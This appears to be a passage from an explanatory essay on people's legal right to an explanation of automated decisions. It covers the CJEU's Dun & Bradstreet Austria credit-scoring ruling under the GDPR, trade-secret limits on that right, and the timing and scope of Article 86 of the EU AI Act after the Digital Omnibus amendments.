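The leading judgment is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The customer relied on the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision.

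The company must describe the procedure and principles that it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula isn't enough. The Court suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. This is close to what Wachter and colleagues proposed for the rejected loan applicant, and a series of changed inputs with their scores could serve the same purpose. But the Court offered this suggestion as one possibility in a case about credit scoring, and did not address autoencoders or images.

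Trade secrets don't automatically excuse a company from giving an explanation. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal one must inform an authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). An operator that won't give the writer its classifier might therefore still have to let an authority examine the relevant information.

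Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when an organisation uses a high-risk AI system as the basis for a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on a person. That person can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. agentliability-eu's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains that the organisation using the system, not its developer, must provide this explanation. The article covers the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, except safety components of critical infrastructure.

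The starting date of Article 86 is unclear. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, left the article unchanged and kept 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. However, for the uses listed in Annex III, it postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027. Article 86 therefore formally applies already, but it depends on a classification that doesn't apply yet. One could argue that the list in Annex III is enough by itself, though that reading is uncertain.

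The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the classification rules apply, unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change. For many existing classifiers, the GDPR may therefore help a person with a disputed label more than the Act does for now, if the decision was automated and the other conditions are met.

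Even where Article 86 applies, a row of digits would provide only part of the explanation it requires. If a benefits office rejected an application because of a misread 7, the applicant would also need to know whether an official checked the digit, what else affected the decision, and whether reading the digit correctly would have changed the outcome.
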